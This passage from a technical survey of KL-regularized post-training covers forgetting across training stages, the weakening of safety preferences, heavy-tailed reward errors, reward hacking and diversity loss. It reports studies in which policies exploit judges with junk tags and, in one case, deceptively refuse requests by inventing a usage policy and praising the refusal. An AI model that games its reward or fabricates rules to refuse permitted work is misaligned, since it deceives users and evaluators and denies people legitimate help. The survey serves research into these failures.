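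Joint training for the same number of steps did not remove the interference. It generally gave better conversation scores and worse mathematics scores than staged training, and even a mixture with 90% mathematics did not match training on mathematics alone. Cai and colleagues reset the reference model between stages but kept the original one for joint training. With separate prompts, this difference would not have changed the ideal outcome, but updates for the two subjects often moved the shared parameters in conflicting directions. Removing the conflicting part of each update, separately within each component of the network, raised the average score by 4.5 points over ordinary joint training.

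Developers of large models have drawn different conclusions from such interference:

- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning in stages resists forgetting because the model generates its own training data. It makes an exception for rewards that conflict on similar prompts, such as one for brevity and one for detailed reasoning.
- *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) finds no universally best order. It uses a later stage of distillation, in which the model learns from other models' judgements of its own responses, to recover abilities that declined along the way.
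- *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that gains in one subject eroded earlier ones when training was sequential. Its developers therefore mix reasoning, coding, agent tasks and general prompts within every stage, and change the proportions from stage to stage.

*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen et al., 2024) shows that the damage from staged training can be permanent. It analyses DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning in a simplified model, and proves that for some datasets the result stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two objectives, however long each stage lasts. The paper proposes choosing one of the two objectives at random for each training step, which converges to the compromise.

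This alternation resembles the repeated projections in the table above, but its steps are small. Alternating between complete stages of training can make a model swing between the two optima, because supervised fine-tuning does not penalize moving away from the previous stage's result.

### Safety behaviour after later tuning

By 2023, researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its safety training. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, examined a related question with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used DPO to train it first on one kind of preference and then on another. Their measure is the share of held-out response pairs for which the tuned model favours the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change:

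| Dataset and order of training | First preference after stage 1 | First preference after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% |

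Two stages of DPO trained a model first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness, with the first stage's model as the reference for the second. The second stage erased about a third of the gain in harmlessness on HH-RLHF and none of it on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the first stage had produced a much stronger preference. Fewer than 1% of the HH-RLHF prompts appeared in both stages, so an unrestricted model would have kept nearly all of the gain in harmlessness.

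Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the two goals directly oppose each other. They found that the gradients were almost perpendicular in every case, with average cosines between −0.007 and 0.028, and suggest that indirect drift is a better explanation. But the test is weak because almost any two directions in a space of 84 million trainable parameters are nearly perpendicular, and a long step in a nearly perpendicular direction can still do damage. They also scored fixed pairs of responses, which does not show how often the model would write something harmful.

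### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

The best evidence that staying close to the base model preserves its other abilities comes from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with seven billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulation. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction-following and programming. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

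For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but substantially worsened performance on the old ones, especially in mathematics. In chemistry, this loss was about the same for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

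The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so every policy that always succeeds has the same score, however far it is from the base model. These models must therefore have stayed close to the base model because of the way training proceeds, not because of the objective.

Shenfeld and colleagues used a toy task to find out which kind of change best predicts forgetting. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and to name a digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so any even digit was correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured its accuracy on clothing.

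The KL divergence on the digit task predicted the loss on clothing with an R² of 0.96, so a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation. Measures of how far the network's weights or internal activations had moved had an R² of at most 0.58. In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

In a more direct test on the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the distribution closest to the base model among those that always give a correct digit, and drew labels for supervised fine-tuning from it. Training on these "oracle" labels preserved more accuracy on clothing than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore protect old abilities if its examples are close enough to what the model would already produce.

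### Which divergence

The forgetting law uses KL(base‖tuned), while minimum-KL updating uses the reverse, KL(tuned‖base). In the toy task, KL(tuned‖base) predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93.

An example shows how the two orders behave. Suppose the base model, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. One tuned model gives each even digit 19.8% and each odd digit 0.2%. Another says "0" 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over the other digits. Both are at least 99% accurate:

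| Tuned model | KL(base‖tuned) | KL(tuned‖base) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all the even digits | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Nearly always says "0" | 3.65 | 1.65 |

Both orders favour the first model, but KL(base‖tuned) penalises the second more heavily for abandoning answers that the base model often gave.

The printed formula for the oracle labels also uses KL(base‖tuned). Taken literally, it is infinite for every candidate if the base model gives any probability to a wrong digit, because an oracle that is always correct must give that digit zero probability. Without the infinite terms, the best candidate keeps the base model's proportions among the correct digits. This candidate is the filtered model, which also minimises KL(tuned‖base), so the inconsistency does not affect the labels.

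The theorem meant to explain reinforcement learning's advantage uses KL(tuned‖base). It describes training as two repeated steps. The first keeps only the current policy's successful responses, which is an I-projection onto the requirement that every response succeed. The second fits the network to those responses. Under certain conditions, repeating these steps converges to the always-successful policy with the smallest KL(tuned‖base). This procedure alternates between one requirement and the set of policies the network can represent, while the earlier procedure alternated between two requirements.

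The conditions are strict. The representable policies must form an exponential family that includes an always-successful policy, and the fitting errors must have a finite sum. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not generally form such a family. Their experiments are better evidence for the general idea. In chemistry, two methods that trained the model on its own current responses kept it closer to the base model than two that used responses from elsewhere. Whether a method also trained the model on wrong answers made little difference.

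### A theory of forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) represented old and new behaviour as two bell curves. When the policy could also have two peaks, minimising KL(policy‖target), as reinforcement learning does, left the old peak almost intact. Minimising KL(target‖policy), as supervised fine-tuning does, reduced the overlap with the old behaviour by 0.12. When the policy could have only one peak, the overlap fell by 0.64 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.70 with reinforcement learning. Even with two peaks, reinforcement learning damaged the old peak if the new behaviour was far enough away.

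Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let w be the weight that the model gives to its old behaviour. If the old and new behaviours do not overlap, and the model already represents the new one correctly, then training on new data alone minimises

KL(new data‖model) = log [1/(1 − w)]

This is 0.69 when w is one half and zero only when w is zero, so the best model drops the old behaviour completely. Adding old examples to the training data prevents this. If they make up 10% of the data, the best w is 10%.

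For reinforcement learning, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan minimise KL(model‖target), where the target gives the old behaviour a weight of α. The minimum is reached when w, the model's weight on the old behaviour, equals α. The old behaviour can still drift, but this drift shrinks exponentially as the difference between the old and new behaviours increases.

The comparison favours reinforcement learning partly because its target includes the old behaviour, while the target for supervised fine-tuning does not. With the same target, supervised fine-tuning would also have its optimum at w = α. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that the result depends on both the choice of targets and the direction of the divergence.

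A KL penalty may not supply such a target. If the new behaviour earns a reward of 1 and the old one earns 0, the tilt multiplies the odds of the old behaviour by exp(−1/β), which is about two billionths when β is 0.05. The old behaviour persists only if it appears on other prompts, where this reward does not apply, and the theory does not distinguish between prompts.

### Limits of the forgetting law

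Chen, Razin and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, using Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 25.5 points on the puzzles but lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it gained 60.4 points on the puzzles and lost nothing on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

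Their results are less favourable to the law itself. Across two small models, three methods and three tasks, the correlation between KL(base‖tuned) and forgetting was only 0.52. These are the figures for Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on two of the tasks, where MMLU is a test of general knowledge and the loss is the average fall in accuracy on other tests:

| Training method | KL on MMLU | Loss | KL on Countdown | Loss |
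|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on its own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's correct answers | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

Within each task, reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss, but the order of the two supervised methods contradicts the law. Comparisons between tasks fit the law even less well. Reinforcement learning on Countdown produced a divergence of 34.9 nats and a loss of 0.9 points, while supervised training on MMLU produced a divergence of 3.0 nats and a loss of 14.0 points. A developer therefore could not use one divergence threshold for every task.

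The first row also shows that training a model on its own answers does not protect against forgetting if all the answers were generated before training. When Chen, Razin and colleagues instead generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy with little or no forgetting.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning. The final model diverged more from the base model than the supervised one did, but it performed better on earlier tasks. It also retained about 68% of the attention heads that the base model had used for the task, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

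Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the earlier tasks, whereas the law concerns divergence on the new task, so their result is not a direct counterexample. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so the experiment does not compare the two methods from the same starting point.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the broader claim that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. They trained vision-language models on a sequence of five recent tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. Reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. Adding GRPO's KL penalty did not reduce the forgetting and made the new tasks harder to learn.

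They argue that the penalty measures divergence on the wrong prompts. For a reward between 0 and 1, they prove that

loss on an old task ≤ √(D/2)

where D is KL(old model‖new model) for whole responses, averaged over the old task's prompts. If D is 0.02 nats, the average reward can change by at most 0.1. Divergence on the new task's prompts gives no such guarantee unless the two sets of prompts are similar. The bound is also compatible with the result from Rojas Nunez and colleagues, because it limits the damage a given divergence can do without implying that a larger divergence does more.

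The learning rate also affects how much a model forgets. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), small models learned English and then Spanish. Among models that reached the same final loss on Spanish, those trained with a lower learning rate forgot less English. Replay, which keeps examples of the old material in training, allowed a higher rate without as much forgetting.

### Small averages and large specific changes

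A tuned model can stay close to its base on average and still change sharply on one kind of request. Suppose the base model refuses a certain kind of request 99% of the time, and the tuned model refuses it 1% of the time. On those requests, KL(base‖tuned) is 4.5 nats. If those requests make up one prompt in a hundred and the model's behaviour on all other prompts is unchanged, the average divergence is only 0.045 nats.

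Benchmark averages have the same weakness. If refusals fall by 12 points on one of six tests and the other five stay the same, the average falls by only two points. A gain on another test could offset even that drop. None of the six language benchmarks in *RL's Razor* tested refusals. Chen, Razin and colleagues included two safety tests, but combined them with the others in the average loss.

Bhandari and colleagues saw this kind of masking. After the helpfulness stage on PKU-SafeRLHF, the overall harmlessness score was slightly higher than before, even though the model's preference for the harmless response had not strengthened in 28.2% of the pairs.

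Even a perfect minimum-KL update changes some behaviours more than others. In the two-trait example, holding the second trait at 50% requires a divergence of 0.520 nats, compared with 0.368 if the trait is allowed to rise. A developer who cares about a particular behaviour therefore has to measure it separately or make it a requirement.

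## Heavy-tailed reward errors: when no closest distribution exists

Earlier sections assumed that one of the distributions meeting each constraint has the lowest KL(q‖a). When a score has no upper limit, there may be no such distribution, because for every distribution that meets the constraint, another also meets it and is closer to the base model. A policy could then have a very high average reward while remaining almost identical to the base model, and a KL penalty would do little to prevent this.

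### When an I-projection exists

Csiszar constructed the I-projection as a limit. He took a sequence of distributions that all meet the constraint and whose divergences from the distribution a approach the lowest possible value, and showed that the sequence converges to a single distribution. If this limit also meets the constraint, it is the I-projection. It always does when the features are bounded, because a tiny change in the probabilities can change an average only slightly. But if a feature is unbounded, a vanishing share of the probability can contribute a fixed amount to the average, and that contribution can disappear in the limit.

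For unbounded features, Csiszar gave another sufficient condition for a closest distribution to exist. If a multiplier λ gives the tilt a finite normalizer Z, slightly larger and slightly smaller multipliers must do so too. The target must also lie strictly inside the range of averages achievable at finite divergence. *Entropic Projections and Dominating Points* (2007) uses the term "generalized" I-projection for the limit of a sequence of distributions in the constraint set whose divergence approaches the infimum. This limit may lie outside the set.

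### Moving a little probability a long way

The tail of a score S is the probability P(S > t) that it exceeds a high threshold t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if exp(λt) × P(S > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every positive λ. This means the tail shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential. Power laws have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

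When a score has a light tail, raising its average requires a definite amount of KL divergence. For example, if the score follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the closest distribution with a mean of 2 is another exponential, at a divergence of 0.307 nats.

Now take a score that is always at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t². Its mean is 2. To raise the mean to 3, pick a threshold t and move probability from the scores below it to those above, keeping the proportions within each group. Scores above t average 2t, so giving them a total probability of about 1/(2t) is enough. The exact share is p = (t + 3)/(2t²), and with b = 1/t² for the old share, the divergence is

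p log(p/b) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − b)]

| Threshold t | Old share above t | New share above t | KL(q‖a), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 6.5% | 0.068 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.515% | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | one in a million | 0.050% | 0.0026 |
| 1,000,000 | one in a trillion | 0.00005% | 0.000006 |

Distributions with a mean of 3 can have a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but only the base distribution has a divergence of exactly zero, and its mean is 2, so no distribution with a mean of 3 is the closest. Exponential tilting can't raise the mean to 3, because for any positive λ, exp(λt) eventually grows faster than the power law decays, which makes Z infinite, and a negative λ lowers the mean. The generalized I-projection here is the base distribution.

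*The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) proves that the infimum of the KL divergence equals the value of a dual problem, even when no multiplier solves it. For a target average c, the dual value is the supremum of λc − log Z over all λ. In this example it is zero, which agrees with the table.

Larger increases in the mean also require little KL divergence. Raising the mean by 1,000 takes 0.0095 nats if the added probability goes to scores above a million, and 0.000013 nats if it goes to scores above a billion. If this score were the reward, the objective J would have no maximum at any penalty weight β.

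### Reward as true value plus error

Kwa and colleagues write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error in measuring it. Their first theorem generalises the construction above to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. For any chosen level and any positive limit, some other distribution has a mean above that level and a divergence from the original below that limit. Their second theorem is that when the distribution is light-tailed, a divergence near zero allows only a small rise in the mean. A third theorem extends the construction to language models whose reward depends only on the finished text. The constructed policy multiplies the probability of every text whose reward is above the threshold by one factor and the probability of every other text by another.

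If V has a light tail and the error X makes U heavy-tailed, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward at a KL divergence near zero, and the second theorem implies that V hardly rises. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that optimising for a measure makes it less reliable. The result does not require V and X to be independent.

The theorems prove that such policies exist, but they don't prove that training will find them. If a run sampled ten million responses from the base model in the example, about ten would score above 1,000 and almost certainly none above a million. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that training with a fixed β would drive the divergence to zero. They expect more trouble when developers adjust β to hold the divergence at a set value, because a policy can then gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme while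 its other responses get worse.

A theorem gives a more reassuring result for light-tailed errors. Suppose the reward is V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average V under the best policy rises without limit as the KL penalty weight β falls towards zero. The best policy reweights outputs by exp(λ(V + X)), where λ = 1/β. This equals exp(λV) × exp(λX), so when V and X are independent, the distribution of V changes exactly as it would if the reward contained no error. If both are normal and X has four times the variance of V, a fifth of any gain in reward is a gain in V.

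The theorem holds only for tails somewhat lighter than its wording suggests. Exponential tails count as light, but the theorem fails when V is exponential with mean 1 and the error X is exponential with mean 2. The tilt exists only for β above 2, and as β falls towards 2, the average error grows without limit while the average of V approaches only 2.

Replacing the KL penalty with a filter that keeps only responses above a reward threshold does not avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast in this setting. If the errors are independent of V and have a sufficiently heavy tail, the average V of the kept responses falls back to its original level as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high reward is most likely to come from a huge error, which carries no information about V. If the tail is instead lighter than any exponential, the average V rises without limit.

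### The tails of real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

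Samples of this size could easily miss a rare fault, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored only about 1.9 points above Llama's average, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a divergence of 13.35 nats. The search was not exhaustive, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

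If errors in reward models have light tails, something other than heavy tails must explain the reward overoptimization, or reward hacking, that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022. They used one reward model as a "gold" standard in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As policies moved away from the base model, they kept gaining reward from the smaller models but eventually scored worse on the gold standard.

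Kwa and colleagues think the likeliest explanation is that error and true value are not independent. They show how much this matters with an example in which V follows a standard normal distribution. The reward equals V when V is outside the range from −1 to 1, and V plus a normal error with a variance of 4 when V is inside it. The error averages zero at every V and has a light tail, yet nearly all the highest rewards go to mediocre responses with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting average of V as 0, but it is actually 1, because responses at the top of the range need the smallest errors to reach a given score. With either limit, the average V stops rising.

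*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that the tail of the error matters a great deal. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal fades slowly as the measure rises, while with power-law errors it can become negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent, and finds that their relationship matters as well as the tail. In one of its examples, large errors tend to occur where the goal is poorly met, so selecting for a high measure favors bad outcomes.

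### Tests of the KL penalty

Recent experiments show that a KL penalty sometimes limits reward hacking, though other methods often do better. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained two Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer and its format, or from a small language model that knew the right answer and scored responses from 1 to 5. They compared a KL penalty with gradient regularization, which penalises the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

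| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, policies learned to exploit the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model lost nearly all its accuracy this way, and the penalty prevented the collapse. With the rule-based reward, which is harder to exploit, the penalty did not help and made the smaller model worse.

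Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards tend to be sharp peaks, where a slight change in the response removes much of the score. A gradient penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where the reward is more accurate. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, so it does not directly cover language models. They also warn that the method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong.

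They found another result that minimum-KL theory cannot explain. In a summarisation task, they periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the current policy. Because exponents add, the ideal policy after i rounds is the same as with a single penalty of weight β/i. Resetting raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β they tried did as well. Since the ideal endpoint is the same, the benefit must have come from the path of training.

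Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, updated the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies trained with them showed the familiar pattern of rising reward and falling gold scores. They left out the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

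Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well on the gold standard by producing deceptive responses. They refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and praised the refusal as appropriate. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Such an experiment can therefore underestimate overoptimization if the gold standard shares the judge's weaknesses.

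The KL penalty did much better in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which varied the penalty's weight within one fine-tuning method. Without the penalty, the rate of strict reward hacking was 41.8–54.7%. At weights from 0.01 to 1, it was at most 0.7%, except under one prompt, where some hacking remained. Larger weights mainly reduced accuracy.

These results are compatible, because a penalty on KL(policy‖base) limits how far a policy moves, whether or not the change is an improvement. It helps most when the exploit is far from the base model's usual behaviour and the useful change is close to it. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that direct alignment methods such as DPO overoptimize more than online methods because they train on a fixed set of preferences, which regularizes the policy poorly once it has moved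 away from the responses in that set.

### Chi-squared and other penalties

The KL divergence charges little for making a rare response common. Suppose a policy raises one kind of response from one in a million to 10%. KL(q‖a) is only 1.06 nats, although the training data for the reward model may not contain a single such response. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

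χ²(q‖a) = ½ Σ a(y) [q(y)/a(y) − 1]²

In the example this is about 5,000. Its size matters because it limits how much worse a reward model can become on the new policy's responses. If e(y) is the model's error, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average |e| under q ≤ √[(1 + 2χ²(q‖a)) × average e² under a]

A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the base model's responses could be wrong by 100 on a response that the base model produces one time in a million. If the new policy produced that response 10% of the time, the reward model's average error would be about 10. The KL divergence from the base model would be only 1.06 nats, which doesn't indicate how large the error has become.

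Huang and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty multiplies no response's probability by more than about 1 + R/β. The KL penalty alone allows a factor of up to exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the two limits are roughly 11 and 22,000. Their method changes one line of DPO, and they prove that the resulting policy performs comparably to any policy that the preference data cover well. The proof assumes bounded rewards and a network that can represent the best policy.

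A chi-squared penalty can also restore the closest distribution for some heavy tails. If a score is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, raising its mean by 1 incurs a chi-squared penalty of at least 0.67. The KL penalty for the same increase can still be arbitrarily close to zero. It is 0.008 nats if probability is moved to scores above 1,000, and 0.00002 nats if it is moved to scores above a million. But the chi-squared penalty has a positive minimum only when the score's variance is finite, and the 1/t² score has infinite variance.

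Developers can also repair the reward while training continues. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model periodically read the policy's responses and write penalties for recurring flaws that the reward model seemed to score highly. A judge then applied the penalties to every response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on external benchmarks, while adding the penalties kept scores improving for longer. Without the penalties, the flaws spread to most responses and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

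### What can go wrong with bounded rewards

A bounded reward gives a finite Z at every β, so the ideal policy exists and the construction cannot keep finding higher scores. If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so every reward model has bounded scores. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its scores become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

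Even when rewards are bounded, a high bound can let a policy gain a lot of average reward while staying close to the original model. Suppose one response in a million scores 1,000 points above the rest, and no score is higher. A policy that gives such responses 0.1% of the time raises average reward by about one point, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats from the original model. Clipping the scores at a low maximum would prevent this, but it can discard real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

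A reward with a low bound can still be inaccurate. Liu and colleagues' judges scored responses from 0 to 9, and the policies still learned to exploit the judges. If a KL penalty had a weight of 0.1, a nine-point difference between two responses would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other by exp(90).

For yes-or-no rewards, the tilt preserves the relative probabilities of accepted responses, so wrong answers that a faulty checker accepts should make up the same share of accepted answers on each prompt before and after training. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this in *Wrong the Same Way* on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a network small enough to calculate every answer's probability. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, the wrong answer had about 12.8% of the total probability of accepted answers.

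When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of accepted wrong answers to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% on average, although the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%. Tripling the learning rate made the shared wrong answer much more common in all ten runs. When each problem had separate parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

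Li and colleagues trace the difference to shared parameters. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer tends to become more probable on the others, and when the checker rejects it, it tends to become less probable. The checker's overall error rate was the same in both conditions, so it alone could not have predicted the outcome. Two repairs to the checker removed the same number of errors but led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues recommend starting repairs with the mistakes that a model repeats across many prompts.

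## Loss of diversity under KL-regularized reinforcement learning

Penalising divergence from the base model is partly meant to keep its responses varied. When the reward is 1 or 0, the ideal policy keeps the base model's relative odds among right answers, so their variety should survive. In practice, training often makes models more accurate but more repetitive, and some solve fewer problems than their base models do when both get hundreds of attempts at each. This loss affects the kind of task the developers trained for, whereas *RL's Razor* concerns the forgetting of other tasks. Different researchers attribute the loss to the target distribution, the limits of the network or the way training proceeds.

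### What the filtered model keeps

Suppose a base model solves a problem by algebra in 18% of its attempts and by a geometric argument in 2%, and gets it wrong in the other 80%. The filtered model, which is the I-projection onto "always right", uses algebra 90% of the time and geometry 10%. Each method becomes five times as common, so the odds between them stay at 9 to 1. Since no right solution becomes rarer, the chance of finding at least one right solution in any number of attempts cannot fall.

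The tilt approaches the filtered model as β falls. Dymetman measures the remaining gap partly by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities. For a yes-or-no reward, this distance equals the probability that the tilt gives a wrong response, which is about 0.02% in the example when β is 0.1. KL(filtered‖tilt) also shrinks to zero as β falls. However, KL(policy‖filtered) is infinite for any policy that is ever wrong, including the tilt at every positive β, because the filtered model gives wrong responses zero probability. Training therefore cannot minimise KL(policy‖filtered) directly.

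Only the KL penalty favors the filtered model over other policies that are always right, and the effect is weak. The filtered model diverges from the base model by 1.61 nats, and a policy that uses only algebra diverges by 1.71. At a β of 0.001, dropping geometry therefore lowers the objective by about 0.0001, as much as one extra mistake in 10,000 responses.

### When the network cannot represent the filtered model

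Dymetman argues that this weak preference fails when the filtered model lies outside the family of distributions that the network can represent. Let p be the tilt, and let q and u be two policies with pass rates μ_q and μ_u. Then

KL(u‖p) − KL(q‖p) = KL(u‖a) − KL(q‖a) + (μ_q − μ_u)/β

As β falls, the last term outweighs the others, so the policy with the higher pass rate scores higher on the objective, however far it is from the base model. In Dymetman's example with five possible responses, one policy passes 93% of the time and is at a total variation distance of 0.07 from the filtered model. Another passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one response, and its distance from the filtered model is 0.54. The second policy scores higher once β is below about 0.06.

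The filtered model would beat both policies if it were available. But a network can memorise one right response, token by token, more easily than it can reproduce the right proportions wherever responses branch. Dymetman therefore expects a small β to push training towards a few memorised responses. He presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

He illustrates it with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. Of the 27 sequences, the nine whose first and last tokens match pass the test. The base model chooses the last token by looking at both earlier ones, and passes about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which looks only at the previous token and so cannot remember the first token when choosing the last. Dymetman calculated every probability and gradient exactly, so sampling noise played no part:

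| β | Entropy, in nats | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%) |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability, is about 2.0. At small β, the policy's total variation distance from the filtered model settled near 0.67, although at least one bigram policy is within 0.37 of that model. Eight randomly generated base models gave the same pattern.

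The limited family explains only part of this collapse. A bigram policy's last token depends only on the middle one, so a policy that always passes can generate at most three sequences, one for each middle token. One such policy divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. It is closer to the base model than a policy that always generates 000, so it scores higher at every β. Its distance from the filtered model is about 0.49. The family therefore limits a policy that always passes to three of the nine valid sequences, but the further fall from three to one seems to come from the optimisation.

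The bigram policy that minimises KL(filtered‖policy) keeps more variety but passes the test only 39% of the time, hardly more often than the base model.

### Collapse when the target is within reach

Dymetman also tried a policy that conditioned on both earlier tokens, so that the policy family contained the filtered model. Gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which shows that the result depends on the path of training.

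The algebra and geometry example shows how a path can lose variety. Give each of the three outcomes its own parameter, its unnormalised log probability, and follow the exact gradient of the average reward without a KL penalty. If μ is the current share of right answers, the parameter for a right solution y rises at the rate

q(y) × (1 − μ)

The more common solution therefore gains faster, even though both earn the same reward. By the time accuracy reaches 90%, geometry has fallen from 2% to 1.8% of all attempts, and at 99% accuracy it is 0.6%. The tilt with 99% accuracy would use geometry in 9.9% of attempts. A small KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the tilt's proportions, but only weakly, and training may stop long before the penalty takes effect.

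*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to the maximisation of average reward, which the KL penalty opposes. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of that outcome, so rare successes receive a larger reward. Without a KL penalty, the outcome probabilities become proportional to the original rewards, so algebra and geometry would have equal shares.

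### A target with little variety

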